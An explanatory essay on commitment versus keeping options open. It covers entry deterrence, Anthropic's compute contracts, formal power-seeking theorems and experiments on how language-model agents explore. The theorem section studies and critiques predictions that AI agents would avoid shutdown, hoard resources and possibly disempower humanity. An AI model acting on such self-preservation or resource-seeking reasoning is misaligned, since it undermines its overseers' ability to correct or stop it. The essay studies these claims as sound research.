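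There is also a limit to how much the firm can credibly threaten to produce. If setting up cost the entrant only 380, no amount of capacity would keep it out, because the established firm would choose to produce at most 50 after entry and the entrant would still make a profit of 20.

Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes, Dixit showed that this result relied on a threat the firm wouldn't want to carry out. In the example above, the firm uses all 48 units even when nobody enters. But in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000), where firms choose capacity and then compete on price, the established firm may leave some capacity unused after deterring entry.

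### When demand is uncertain

A firm that commits early also gives up the chance to adjust to news about demand. To compare that loss with the effect on the rival, suppose two firms have no costs and the price equals *a* minus their total output. At first, both firms know only the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of *a*.

If one firm commits to an output q before a is known, the other sees both q and a and does best by producing (a − q)/2. The price is then also (a − q)/2, so the committed firm earns q(m − q)/2 on average. Its best choice is q = m/2, which earns

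m²/8.

If both firms wait until a is known and then choose at the same time, each produces a/3 and earns a²/9. The average of a² is m² + s², so each earns on average

(m² + s²)/9.

Commitment is better when s² is less than m²/8, which means when s is below about 35 percent of m. With m at 100, committing earns 1,250 whatever s is. Waiting earns 1,156 if s is 20 and 1,389 if s is 50. (The formulas assume that a never falls so low that the second firm would want to produce nothing or less.)

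Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because a firm that waits can sell more when demand is high and less when it is low, so it gains more from good news than it loses from bad. This is the option value from the forest and widget examples, but here a rival also reacts to the decision to wait. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied the trade-off between committing and waiting in markets with a few competing firms.

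The committed firm gains at its rival's expense. With s at 20, the firm that moves second earns 725 on average, compared with 1,156 if both waited. But the second firm's flexibility becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows, and once s is above half of m, that firm earns more than the one that committed.

Both firms may also try to commit. If each must announce whether it will commit or wait before either chooses an output, and s is 20, each does better to commit whatever the other does. But if both commit, each produces m/3 and earns 1,111 on average, less than if both had waited. The result is worse if each firm wrongly believes it is first, much as in Schelling's exchange of letters. Each then produces m/2, and if a turns out to be 100, the price is zero.

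Uncertainty also makes it harder to keep an entrant out. Suppose that in the capacity example, the 120 in the price formula is equally likely to be 110 or 130. The entrant pays its 450 before it knows the number, but builds its capacity afterwards. Because it can adjust its capacity, it gains more if the number is 130 than it loses if the number is 110. The established firm then needs a capacity of just over 50 to deter it, instead of just under 48.

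### Early investments that gain from uncertainty

A firm can also invest early without committing to how much it will later produce. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, modelled an investment that makes a firm better able to exploit future growth. The firm wins a larger share of the market because potential rivals stay out or existing ones make room for it. When this advantage is strong, greater uncertainty encourages the firm to invest early.

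Suppose an investment would keep the other firm out, but the investor could still choose its output after learning a. The investor would then earn a²/4 instead of a²/9. With m at 100, this raises its average earnings by 1,389 if s is zero and by 1,736 if s is 50. If the investment costs 1,500, it is worthwhile only when s is above about 28.

The firm that committed to an output in the earlier example gained only a higher price when demand was unexpectedly strong. This investor can also expand, and has no rival to share the extra sales with. Whether uncertainty is a reason to avoid a commitment therefore depends on what the commitment fixes. A contract to deliver a set quantity fixes the firm's output, while a research laboratory could make the firm a better competitor in any market that develops.

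The firm must also have a reason to invest now. Suppose a will be either 50 or 150, so s is 50. Investing now is worth 236 after its cost. Waiting, and investing only if a is 150, would be worth 813 if the firm could still keep its rival out then. Investing early makes sense here only because the rival would otherwise enter during the delay.

Customers can react to a commitment too. People may hesitate to adopt a new communication standard if they fear that nobody else will use it. In *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries*, Lin and Kulatilaka (2007) found that a firm's early investment can persuade them to adopt its standard. When uncertainty is high, this benefit often outweighs the value of waiting, especially if each user gains a lot from others using the same standard.

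### Lasting advantages and later revision

Ghemawat's claim that lasting success depends on commitment makes sense when rivals can copy each other. If firms could freely adopt and drop any strategy, rivals would copy whatever worked and differences in profit would disappear. A lasting difference therefore requires something that rivals can't quickly acquire and the firm can't easily abandon, such as a specialized plant, a reputation or years of accumulated skill.

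According to this argument, commitment is necessary for lasting success but not sufficient. The argument explains lasting failure equally well, because a firm that builds the wrong steel plant will also differ from its rivals for years. That fits Scherer's point about Honda's rivals.

Managers also don't have to choose between commitment and flexibility once and for all. The review *Real options theory in strategic management* connects the tension between the two to how firms stage their decisions. For example, a firm might build one production line now and decide about a second when it knows more.

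The output example shows how well staging can work. Suppose a is equally likely to be s above or s below its mean of 100. One firm commits to a minimum output before it learns a, and can add to it when the other firm chooses its output. The table gives the committing firm's average earnings with the best minimum in each case.

| Standard deviation of a | Commit to an output of 50 | Both wait | Commit to a minimum and add later |
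|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 1,111 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 1,156 | 1,250 |
| 35 | 1,250 | 1,247 | 1,277 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 1,389 | 1,406 |

When s is 50, the firm's best minimum is 25. If demand is low, the firm is stuck with 25 and its rival cuts back. If demand is high, the firm expands to 50. Setting the minimum at 25 works better than either committing fully or waiting. When s is 20 or less, the firm does best by setting the minimum at 50, and it never expands beyond that.

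The firm can safely keep the option to expand because it doesn't weaken the minimum. An option to retreat, such as a known readiness to sell a factory, would weaken it, because the rival would no longer have to take the minimum seriously. Managers who want both strategic advantage and flexibility should therefore look for revisions that their rivals don't care about or that would only make the firm stronger.

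### What established firms do

In theory, firms can profit from building idle plants to deter entry, but they don't seem to do so very often. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examined 38 chemical industries using statistical models of investment and individual cases. Established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry, and they generally invested in much the same way as entrants.

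This counts more against Spence's version of the theory than against Dixit's, in which the established firm uses everything it builds. A researcher looking for idle plants would miss the firm in the example that builds 48 units instead of 45. The similarity between entrants and established firms is better evidence that deterrence was uncommon, since an entrant doesn't yet have a position to protect and so has less reason to build extra capacity.

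A companion study, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), looked at what happened after entry in 39 chemical industries. In highly concentrated industries, established firms invested faster after a newcomer arrived, but cut back when another established firm expanded. In less concentrated industries, they made no such distinction. So some firms did respond aggressively to newcomers, but only after the newcomers had committed themselves. A firm known for doing this might deter the next entrant, much as Schelling's negotiators rely on their reputations.

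Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied the threat of entry more directly in a 2008 paper on US airlines. When Southwest Airlines served the airports at both ends of a route but didn't yet fly between them, it was likely to start soon. Established airlines cut their fares on these routes, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying them. The evidence was mixed on whether the established airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its arrival. An airline can easily raise a fare again, so a fare cut is a weak commitment unless it wins customers who will stay loyal.

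### Anthropic's computing contracts

AI companies now make some of the largest commitments in business. They rent most of their computing power from other firms and often agree years ahead to pay for it. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed commitments to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of this no matter how little customers use its models.

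Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to an amended filing on November 10 reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

These contracts could discourage rivals in the way Dixit described. Once Anthropic has to pay for computing power whether it uses it or not, it loses little by selling access to its models cheaply, so a newcomer should expect low prices. Competitors also can't use the capacity Anthropic has reserved, which matters while chips and data centres are scarce. The public filing lets rivals see the commitment, and the minimum payments make much of it costly to reverse.

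The timing fits less well, because Anthropic's main competitors are already in the market and OpenAI announced very large computing contracts of its own in 2025. The contracts may still discourage smaller companies from trying to catch up, but among the leaders the situation looks more like the case where both firms commit and end up worse off.

Some of the contracts are also less binding than their total value suggests. Anthropic's agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month is worth up to $45 billion by May 2029. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital, so at any moment Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion. Even if a contract were stricter, the supplier might renegotiate rather than let its customer go bankrupt, just as the third party in Schelling's example might release the buyer from the bet.

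On the other reading, the contracts mainly expose Anthropic to a fall in demand. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk to them.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the obligations due in the next twelve months. It also has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But if the $451.6 billion in obligations includes the first year's payments, the rest average about $117 billion a year through 2030,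 so revenue has to keep growing quickly.

The evidence for exposure is more direct than the evidence for deterrence. Anthropic warns investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, while the case for deterrence is inferred from the theory. At a conference in December 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei gave a different reason for buying ahead, saying that customers would go to competitors if Anthropic ran short of capacity. A company could want to avoid that even if its contracts had no effect on rivals' plans.

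The contracts may also be closer to Kulatilaka and Perotti's early investment than to a commitment to a fixed output. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If more computing leads to better models, it could help the company in whatever markets develop, so uncertainty about demand would be less of a reason to wait. That argument is weaker if competitors buy just as much computing, because Anthropic would lose its advantage over them and still have to make the payments.

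Amodei also said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. This resembles the strategy of committing to a minimum and adding more later. In the output example, a firm can add to its commitment at no extra cost, but an AI company that underestimates demand has to find extra capacity at short notice, when its rivals may be short of it too. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

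## What power-seeking theorems say about keeping options open

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems capable enough to pursue their own goals would have certain "basic drives" whatever those goals were, such as a drive to acquire resources. Following these drives generally gives an agent more influence and freedom of action, according to *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

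The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that some means, such as resources or survival, serve a wide range of final goals. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants poems can both use money and computers, and neither is likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means. Other writers have included keeping options open among them, which is hard to reconcile with the firms and mathematicians that did well by narrowing their options.

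### A theorem about most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the prediction using a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. In each period it picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The agent knows its goal and how the world works, and it chooses the plan with the highest total reward, where each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ.

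Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left door leads to a room with no way out. The right door leads to a hall, where the robot can stay or go on to either of two more rooms, which also have no way out. Each place has a fixed reward, which the robot receives for every period it spends there.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's POWER as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

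POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best total reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent gets after s. The factor in front turns this total into an average per period.

If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the left room has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot can only get that room's reward, which averages 1/2. The hall has a POWER of 3/4, because the robot can settle in whichever of three places has the highest reward, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4.

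These figures depend on how likely each goal is, which nobody knows. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" goals by rearranging rewards. If a robot gets a reward only in the left room, moving that reward to the hall or either far room produces three other goals, all of which favour the right door. Most goals favour an action in this sense if, for every goal, at least as many of its rearranged versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

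Their Proposition 6.9 gives a condition under which most goals favour keeping options open. The futures available after one action must include all those available after the other, once the labels of some pairs of states are swapped. This holds here because going left and staying forever has the same pattern as going right and staying in the hall forever, and the right door also leads to two other rooms. The proposition also requires that the robot have no other route to these places. Most goals therefore favour the right door, however patient the robot is.

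With the rewards above, the right door is better with probability 1/2 + γ/4. That is about 73 percent when γ is 0.9, and it approaches 75 percent as the robot becomes perfectly patient. For a patient robot, only the reward where it finally settles matters. Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the right door.

Turner and colleagues prove a broader theorem for perfectly patient agents, which compares only the states or cycles where an agent could end up. They apply it to shutdown, which they model as a state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible endings. A patient player would therefore avoid immediate death under most goals that could be defined on the game's states, even though few of those goals resemble the game's real score.

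However, a path with more POWER is not always the better choice for most goals. In one of their examples, one path leads to three places to settle and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to two of the same three and has a POWER of 2/3. A patient agent takes the first path for only a third of goals. For the others, the first path is a detour to a place the agent can reach more directly by the second.

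### Who is uncertain, and about what

The theorem and the economic theory of option value both favour keeping options open, but for different reasons. The firm in Pindyck's widget example waits because it doesn't know next year's price. The robot knows everything, including its own goal. Only an outside observer is uncertain about which goal the robot has.

The formulas look alike because both take the average of a maximum. Option value averages over different things that might happen to one decision-maker, while POWER averages over different agents, each of which knows what it wants. The hall's 3/4 is an average across robots, and the extra rooms are worth nothing to a robot that likes the hall best.

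A fully informed robot also has no reason to keep its options open once it can reach its favourite place. For a patient robot, a quarter of goals lead through the left door, a quarter lead to the hall and stop there, and half lead through the hall to one of the far rooms. So three quarters of goals favour the door with more options, but three quarters also end with the robot in a room it can never leave. The theorem predicts which way an agent will turn at a fork, but the agent may commit completely after that.

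Real agents are uncertain about the world, so they can also have the economic reason to keep options open, if what they might learn by waiting outweighs what they lose by waiting.

Even an agent that wants to preserve its POWER can specialize if it can quickly change back, because it gives up very little POWER by doing so. Turner and colleagues show that when an agent can move between two states in either direction in one period, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Similarly, a firm with a low retooling cost can afford to specialize in a changing market.

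Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that can't always find the best plan. In their example, going right leads to three possible outcomes and going left leads to two. But two of the outcomes on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so a learner would almost certainly never find them, and going left gives it more usable power. On this measure, an agent that divides its practice among many tasks may have options it isn't skilled enough to use.

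### When specialization changes the odds

The robot's left room offers fewer options and no advantage to make up for that. Specialization usually does bring an advantage, because scale and experience make the specialist better at its task. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it commits to producing A. If it stays flexible, it can choose to try for A, B or C, but it succeeds with probability 0.5. It produces nothing if it fails, whether or not it committed.

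An agent that wants only A should commit, since a 0.9 chance of getting it is better than a 0.5 chance. An agent that wants only B or only C should stay flexible, since committing would give it no chance of getting what it wants. An agent that values every product should commit if A is worth more than five ninths as much to it as its favourite.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to this choice. The flexible plan never gives a 90 percent chance of any outcome, so no relabelling of outcomes makes it contain a copy of the committed plan. The share of agents that commit then depends on the kinds of goals agents have.

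| The agent's values | Commit, if nothing is worth 0 | Commit, if nothing is as likely to be valued as any product |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 33% | 25% |
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Each outcome is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 | 63% | 36% |

In the middle column, the descriptions on the left apply only to A, B and C. In the last column, they apply to all four outcomes, including getting nothing, and indifferent agents choose at random.

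The last column never exceeds 50 percent because committing can be better only for an agent that prefers A to nothing. If agents are equally likely to prefer either, at most half will commit. People usually build an AI system to produce something, so the middle column seems more realistic. In that column, most agents with broad tastes commit, even though they lose two of their three options.

POWER is just as sensitive to which goals are averaged. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If getting nothing is valued in the same way as the other outcomes, the flexible plan has a POWER of 0.625 and the committed plan 0.5. If getting nothing is always worth 0, the committed plan has the higher POWER, 0.45 against 0.375.

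In the example, the specialist also has to make A. If the agent could commit to any of the three products and succeed with probability 0.9, every agent that wanted one of them would commit to its favourite. Such an agent would stay flexible if it were unsure which product it would want or be able to use later, and flexibility would then again have option value in the economic sense.

### Tarsney's four ways to compare power

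*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework than Turner and colleagues do. An agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. At each position, the agent has a menu of lotteries, each a probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about from there. It chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

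Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random to represent ignorance about its goals. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of utilities, and makes the agent almost certain to care about something. Tarsney then defines four ways one position can give more power than another.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery on the other menu, and others too | More likely to take it than not |
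| Interiority | A menu that extends beyond the other in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to take it as not |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, after relabelling outcomes | More likely to take it than not |

More money might give an agent power in the sense of interiority, if it improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Survival usually gives power at least in the sense of inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could probably get much the same lottery by doing nothing.

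None of the four relations ranks the committed plan against the flexible menu. The committed plan has a 90 percent chance of its most likely outcome, and every flexible plan has at most a 50 percent chance of any outcome. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change these probabilities, so the flexible menu doesn't include the committed lottery. The committed plan is a single lottery, so it can't include the flexible menu's three. Tarsney expects most real choices to be like this, because nearly every action closes off something that another would leave open.

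A looser relation than Tarsney's could rank this pair. In the table of agents' values, flexibility is the more common choice when agents are as likely to value nothing as anything else. But Tarsney proves that no relation can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose.

The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome entirely, than in the second, where the outcome still has a one-in-six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second position, where it has a half chance of getting it instead of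 a third. Predicting which position agents will choose therefore requires knowing whether they like most outcomes or only a few.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose the flexible agent could get A, B or C with probability 0.95, or choose to get nothing. It could then do everything the specialist can, so an agent that wanted A would do better by staying flexible. Specialization has an advantage only when flexibility makes the agent worse at its task, and an agent close to absolute power would be good at everything.

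Most agents would therefore be tempted by near-absolute power unless pursuing it meant giving up a great deal or they already expected to do well without it. Tarsney thinks we may learn much less from this convergence on seeking power about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

### Biases that survive random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses similar tools but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks what it would probably choose. In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. When there are more acts or later decisions, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later.

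The first and third biases conflict in the choice between 0.9 and 0.5. Gallow scores how little a plan leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. Committing scores 0.91, and each of the three flexible plans scores 0.71. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it gets an outcome, so it can value A made by a specialist differently from A made by a generalist.

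If those values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, committing is the best of the four plans about 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if all four depended equally on chance. The agent still stays flexible about 71 percent of the time, because three of the four plans start with that choice.

The bias towards more choices doesn't mean the agent will keep its options open for long. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. Nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, so a random agent will probably wait on the first day. But all ten plans end with the agent taking one prize and giving up the rest.

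The bias towards having more choices is also not a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can stop safely now or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All else being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

Keeping the same desires is a kind of commitment, since an agent that protects its present goals gives up the chance to adopt others. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

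Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own abilities. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. On a simple account, a means promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The ability to make B and C doesn't promote an agent's goal of getting A in this sense, and it can make success less likely if keeping that ability requires the agent to give up some skill at making A.

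### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines whether arguments like these support the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. For example, money would help Thorstad in many ways, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

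Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. First, a tendency to avoid shutdown or preserve options is much weaker than a willingness to disempower everyone else. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Third, their definition of power is also compatible with an agent that wants a stronger position in order to help people.

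The next objection is to how the theorem counts options. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of nine places in the outside world or in a single shutdown state. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, it avoids shutdown 90 percent of the time. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states, then by the same calculation the agent enters it 91 percent of the time.

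If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Counting a factory's products is a poor way to measure its flexibility for the same reason. A plant that can paint one chair in 91 colours has 91 products, but they won't help much if people stop buying chairs.

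A defender of the theorem could reply that the states should reflect differences real agents care about. That seems right, but then we need to know something about agents' goals before we can count their options.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in principle have had the opposite values, but their upbringing and moral understanding made that unlikely, so their kindness isn't merely luck. Designers likewise don't choose a system's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad (2024) made a similar point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* about theorems that assume almost nothing about an agent's designers.

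This objection matters a great deal for specialization. If each agent in the example above were equally likely to want only A, only B or only C, a third would commit. If nine in ten wanted only A because developers had built them to make it, nine in ten would commit. Commercial developers often want a system to be good at a particular job, so assuming random goals may make flexibility look more attractive than it would be to the agents people build.

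Turner and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that designers usually try to choose good goals and that some rearrangements are more likely than others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of agents that don't choose optimally. These results concern decision procedures that one can redirect towards different goals by changing their settings, as one often can with AI training. The tendency to seek power appears in a larger share of settings as the power at stake grows.

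That is a partial answer, because it connects the theorem to a feature of real training methods but doesn't establish which settings developers will choose. Tarsney's response to Thorstad's earlier paper offers a different defence, which is that the exact probabilities matter less than they seem to, because even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular agent will specialize.

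### Specializing to gain general resources

So far, an agent that wants B has had to make B itself. Suppose instead that an agent that wants only B commits to A and can then trade A for B with probability t. It gets B with probability 0.9t, which is better than the flexible plan's 0.5 if t is above about 56 percent. A surgeon similarly uses the income from one narrow skill to buy food, housing and holidays.

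With a perfectly reliable market, the specialist can get A, B or C with probability 0.9. If it can also discard its product, it can reproduce every lottery on the flexible menu. Tarsney's inclusion relation then ranks committing above staying flexible. An agent that gave up the ability to make B and C would gain power, because it could buy more than it could have made.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model why an agent would want general resources. They divide the universe into regions. In each period, the agent decides how to use its resources in each region, and this determines which actions it can take there. Some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state.

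The main results concern a region whose condition doesn't matter to the agent. The region may offer what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and some more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without outside resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

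The same is true if the agent cares somewhat about the region but gains enough elsewhere to make up for any loss there. If the worst possible outcome in the region would lower its utility by 5 units, and the resources would raise it by 8 units elsewhere, the agent takes the resources.

In this model, an agent that doesn't care about chairs still has a reason to build a specialized factory that makes only chairs if that factory earns the most money. Whatever brings in resources the agent can use for its final goal is valuable, and the ability to make many products has no value of its own.

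Even resources are only a means, because the agent's utility depends on the final state. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe example, the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can burn bits to get energy and use the energy to change other bits from 0 to 1. If it doesn't care about one region, and enough bits elsewhere start at 0, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one, and uses the energy to set bits to 1 elsewhere.

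In the model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than taking them by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that an agent much more powerful than humanity might have no reason to trade. A less powerful specialist depends on its customers, so it has a reason to keep them in business, but it is also vulnerable if they stop buying. If demand for A might collapse, the specialist can keep its factory specialized and stay flexible by saving some of its earnings in a form that it could use to retool.

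The case for acquiring resources has weaknesses too. Only the final state counts in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, so an agent loses nothing by taking time to gather resources. That assumption would fail for Gallow's milk-delivering agent. The model also assumes that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and is separate from its environment. Tarsney considers resources a weaker example of convergence than survival or information, because few resources help with every goal.

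Specialization therefore weakens the prediction that capable agents will keep their options open more than it weakens the prediction that they will acquire resources. An agent may have good reason to give up options when doing so makes it much better at something it wants to do or can sell. Specializing can also increase its income, so a narrow range of skills is little evidence that it isn't gaining power. To judge whether it is, an observer would also have to check how much money, computing power or other general resources the agent controls, and whether it can use them for something else.

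## Experiments on whether AI agents keep options open

The power-seeking theorems mostly describe agents that always choose the best plan for their goals. Today's AI agents are language models that choose actions one at a time, often after writing out their reasoning, and they don't always choose well. Such an agent might give up options because doing so serves its goal, or because it never looked for anything better. Experiments on exploration help distinguish these two reasons.

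### Settling on an early favourite

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on a bandit problem, described in text as a room with coloured buttons. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

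The largest model could apply a better method but often did not act on the result. When the researchers had it use UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options tried less often, it correctly identified the button UCB would select 87 percent of the time. But even when its calculation was right, it was nearly three times as likely to press the best button it had already tried as the one UCB selected.

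Newer models also explore too little, at least when they do little reasoning. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents took unreliable measurements of various options and then picked one. The table splits the shortfall from the best possible score (about 8.8) into two parts.

| Model | Score of final pick | Lost by not finding a better option | Lost by choosing wrongly among options found |
|---|---|---|---|
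| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

All four models lost more from poor exploration than from poor selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best options but did no better overall because it more often picked the wrong one. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

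Agents can also settle too early on whom to work with. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent gave a job to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. In most runs it settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one.

An agent can stick with a favourite and lose little, though. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that might yield gold. When one planet paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, each model averaged between 72 and 75 payouts on its better settings, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing the better planet. When both planets paid out 25 percent of the time, the models usually stuck with one of them, which did not lower their expected payouts.

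Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these choices and found slow learning and almost no randomness. This resembles the "cautious exploitation" that performed well in Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulations. But the test inflated the language models' results, because they nearly always started with the first planet listed, which happened to be the better one. The language models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

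### When payoffs change

Settling early should do more harm when the best option changes. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four options whose average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drifted at random over 300 rounds. These averages also tended to return towards 50. Without the random drift, their distance from 50 would have halved about every 42 rounds.

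The 31 human participants did best. Language models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse without reasoning, but reasoning brought some of them closer to the human level. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 beat the standard bandit algorithms, which assume that payoffs stay fixed. The language models typically relied most heavily on their favourite options around round 50 and explored more only once the changes became obvious, while people explored at a steadier rate.

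The models explored too little, and their exploration was also poorly directed. Without reasoning, they chose more randomly than people but didn't seek out the options they knew least about. Reasoning made them less random, but they still did very little of this directed exploration. An agent can therefore switch often and still learn little about its alternatives.

In an older test, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. After the rule switched from colour to shape, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 25.1 percent right, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). Most of the models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) worked out the first rule faster than people did, though this doesn't necessarily mean they would be quick to abandon it when it changed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the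 Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model built to imitate human participants, on two options whose payoffs swapped halfway through. In some runs, Centaur never switched.

Agents that do practical computer work have similar trouble. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could complete and changed something the successful strategy relied on, such as which tools existed or where to find them. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable, but agents did substantially worse. They often saw evidence of the change but didn't work out what had gone wrong. The agents showed inertia even though they had no equipment to scrap and could have changed strategy at any time.

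### Choosing what opens further possibilities

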